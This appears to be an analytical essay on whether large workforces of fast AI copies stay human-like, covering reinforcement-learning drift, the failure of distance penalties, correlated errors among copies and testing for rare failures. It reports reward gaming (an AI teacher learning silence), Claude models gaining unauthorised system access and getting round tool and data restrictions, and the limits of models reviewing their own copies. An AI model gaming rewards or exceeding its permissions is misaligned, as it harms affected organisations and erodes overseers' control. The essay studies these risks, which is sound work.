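Reinforcement learning can change a model's performance while barely changing most of its writing. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a base model with two reinforcement-trained versions, token by token. The probabilities for the next token had barely changed at 83% of positions in one version and 98% in the other. But as the base model wrote answers to competition mathematics problems, replacing about 38 tokens per answer with the more conservatively trained version's choices raised accuracy from 8% to 25%. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained version's answers removed the whole gain. The swapped words mostly looked reasonable, so a reader comparing the two models sentence by sentence might see little difference.

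Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that training that scores only the final answer puts no limit on how far a model's written reasoning can drift from human language. Training a model to copy fixed examples does limit this drift. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest score a model can reach. But they count no longer making the mistakes people make as drift, so a model could drift far by being right more often while still writing plain English.

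Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning in practice tends towards the solution closest to the starting model. Sullivan and Koller's experiments suggest that this tendency fails when a model has to learn new behaviour. They trained three models on school mathematics and tested whether other models could guess each one's final answer from part of its reasoning. One model could already solve most of the problems it would solve after training, and its reasoning stayed readable. The other two had to learn new behaviour, and their reasoning became harder to follow than that of versions trained on worked solutions. The models were very small and readability is an indirect measure, but the result is a warning for a proposal that relies on people reading what the copies write.

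### Planners that imitate and imitators that plan

Why a model imitates people partly determines how much it matters if the model drifts away from human behaviour. Christiano distinguishes a model that plans because it imitates people, who plan, from a planner that imitates people because doing so serves an aim of its own. The two could give identical answers to ordinary questions. But if imitation no longer served the planner's aim, the planner would stop behaving like a person, while the imitator would keep doing what it predicted a person would do.

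Christiano thought the language models of the time were clearly closer to the first kind. The easiest way to get one to solve a hard problem was to have it imitate a person solving the problem. He expected real systems to be a mixture, and didn't think argument alone could settle when the second kind might take over.

People who expect that to happen early argue that a human brain is very complicated to describe, so a simpler program might predict people more efficiently by reasoning about the world that shaped them. Reasoning that well may require planning. Christiano counted each more capable model of the first kind as weak evidence against an early change. That evidence is strongest for models that have only learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning rewards a plan for succeeding even if no person would have made it, so a research model could start by imitating people and then learn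 to plan in ways it didn't get from them.

### Closeness to a learned imitator

A penalty for moving away from a starting model that imitates people can fail to keep the copies human-like, even when the penalty works as intended. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen.

The penalty can fail because it measures distance from the imitator, not from the people it learned from. Suppose these people would never do some harmful thing. The imitator was trained on a limited number of examples, which don't rule the act out, so it gives the act a probability of one in 1,000. An AI that always does the harmful thing is then only 6.9 nats from the imitator (the natural logarithm of 1,000), although it is infinitely far from the people. If developers allow a total distance of 10 nats, this AI is within the limit.

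The gap is worst in new situations. One possible theory is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event, then do whatever maximizes the score. Until that event occurs, this theory fits the records as well as the true theory does, so an ideal imitator can count it as less likely only because it is more complicated. If describing the extra behaviour takes 30 bits, the imitator still assigns it about a billionth of the weight of the true theory. An AI can follow that behaviour for a one-time penalty of about 21 nats, then pursue the score indefinitely with almost no further penalty.

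More data helps very little. The simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex as the records grow, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. An AI playing a teacher earned reward when a student's replies sounded positive, and had a fixed budget for moving away from Mixtral's normal behaviour over the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. The first few silences used much of the budget, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the AI stayed silent less consistently. A budget of 10 nats lets the AI adopt behaviour that the imitator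 would show about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering with silence.

Longer conversations on the same total budget had a smaller average distance per token but at least as large a share of silences, so a developer who checked only the average would see an improvement. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's conversations over the trained teachers' at least 84% of the time.

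The theory assumes an ideal learner that nobody can build, and a teacher going silent is not a catastrophe. The result also concerns an AI that seeks a score. Copies that only imitate would rarely go silent, because nothing would push them towards it, so the purest version of the many-copies proposal avoids the problem. A lab that adds reinforcement learning or picks the best of many answers does not avoid it. Picking the best of 60,000 answers moves a copy about as far from pure imitation as the smaller budget in the experiment allowed.

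Cohen and colleagues propose measuring distance from the earlier imitator that asks for help when unsure. With high probability, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the real person would, so staying close to it means staying at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. People would also be a bottleneck for a large workforce until requests for help became rarer. If a million copies each took 50 steps a second and asked for help once in a million steps, people would receive 50 requests every second, though one answer could serve many copies.

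### A thousand years among copies

At 1,000 times human speed, a copy would live through a thousand years in one calendar year, perhaps with only copies of itself for company. Even an exact copy of a kind and sensible scientist might come to want very different things after a few centuries. No person has lived like that, so it is unclear what "human-like" would mean for such a copy.

Small differences also add up over long runs. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 4.3 million a day. If it differs from a person by an average of 0.0001 nats per token, the total is about 430 nats a day, many times what the silent teacher needed. Most of that difference could be harmless habits of wording, but the total doesn't show whether it is.

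The evidence on long runs comes from work sessions of hours or days, not centuries. Even in these sessions, some agents stop improving until somebody discards the session, whereas people can usually recover from a bad week without losing their memories. A lab could keep its copies in conditions that the human records cover by restarting them often and giving them tasks of ordinary human length, but it would give up the long, uninterrupted thought that makes speed valuable.

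Working among copies of oneself is also unfamiliar, and developers may not leave the copies to handle it as people would. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that labs will replace hand-written instructions for teams with large-scale training, in which models learn by trial and error how to divide work and settle conflicts. This would make teams more productive, but the copies would learn their social behaviour by maximising a score. It would also weaken the hope that training a whole workforce on its results will be too expensive to happen often.

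Unfamiliar circumstances have already led to trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. A human tester told the same thing might also have broken into those systems.

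Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported milder cases, including some in which Claude got round restrictions on data or on its own tools. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal effect on the outside world. Human employees get round restrictions too, so such cases don't by themselves show that Claude has left the human-like distribution. To find out, somebody would have to give people the same tasks and restrictions, then compare how often they and Claude get round the restrictions.

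### A hundred Einsteins

A workforce of copies can be unlike any human workforce even if each copy is convincingly human. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Einstein and Bohr disagreed deeply about the theory, while a hundred Einsteins would share the same doubts. Trammell considers the lack of variety among copies of today's models a severe limitation.

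Similarity between copies weakens discovery because some ideas require a particular background. If one researcher in a hundred has the background to see the answer to a problem, a group of 100 researchers chosen at random has a 63% chance of including such a person. A hundred copies of one randomly chosen researcher have a 1% chance, apart from any variety due to luck and different instructions. Reinforcement learning can make this worse. In one of Yue and colleagues' training runs, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

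Shared errors weaken checking even more. Suppose each reviewer misses a fifth of serious flaws. If five reviewers make independent mistakes, all five will miss only about one flaw in 3,000. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, a tenth of the flaws will get past all five, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot won't help. The AI reviewers that ran on the same few models and missed the same mistakes had this problem.

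Averaging the copies' judgements has a similar limit. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, then n copies are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent judges, and a million are worth just under ten.

Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can retrain a neural network far more freely than anyone can change a brain. Sullivan and Koller's experiments suggest that even separate training runs on the same problems can produce some variety. In the two models whose language drifted, it drifted in a different direction in each run. But the versions from different runs also became worse at following one another's reasoning, so this kind of variety could make checking harder. Each new variant might also have its own faults, so a lab would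 have to test them all.

### How to test for human-likeness

The obvious way to test whether a model acts like a person is to record what people do and calculate how much probability the model gives to those actions, as Binz and colleagues did. Their data come from psychology experiments, so a lab would need similar records of professionals doing research. It would also have to test the finished model under the conditions it will work in, including long projects, teams of copies and tasks that reward cheating.

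This test can miss the most dangerous departures from human behavior. If a copy behaves exactly like a person 99% of the time and does something no person would do the other 1%, it still gives every human action 99% of the correct probability, so its score falls by only 0.01 nats per action. A lab therefore also has to look at what the copies do and ask how often people would do the same. It should add up the differences over whole projects, since a handful of decisions can matter more than thousands of ordinary words.

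No single measure of a copy's distance from the human-like distribution will be enough to tell whether it is still human-like. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared how far training had moved models with how much worse they got at other tasks, and found a correlation of only 0.52. Two models equally far from the human-like distribution may have changed in very different ways, so people still have to look at what changed.

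Rare behaviour is the hardest to test for. If a lab observes no failures in N independent runs, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/N. For a million runs to have a 99% chance of no failures, copies must fail less than once in 100 million runs, and showing that would take about 300 million runs without a failure. Searches of that size are possible. After finding its four security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no others as serious. But those transcripts came from many different kinds of work, and a model that reviews its own copies may miss the same problems they do.

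A lab could use such a search to show that its copies almost never do a particular thing it has learned to look for. The lab couldn't show that the copies match people in rare situations, because nobody has records of people doing the same research hundreds of millions of times.
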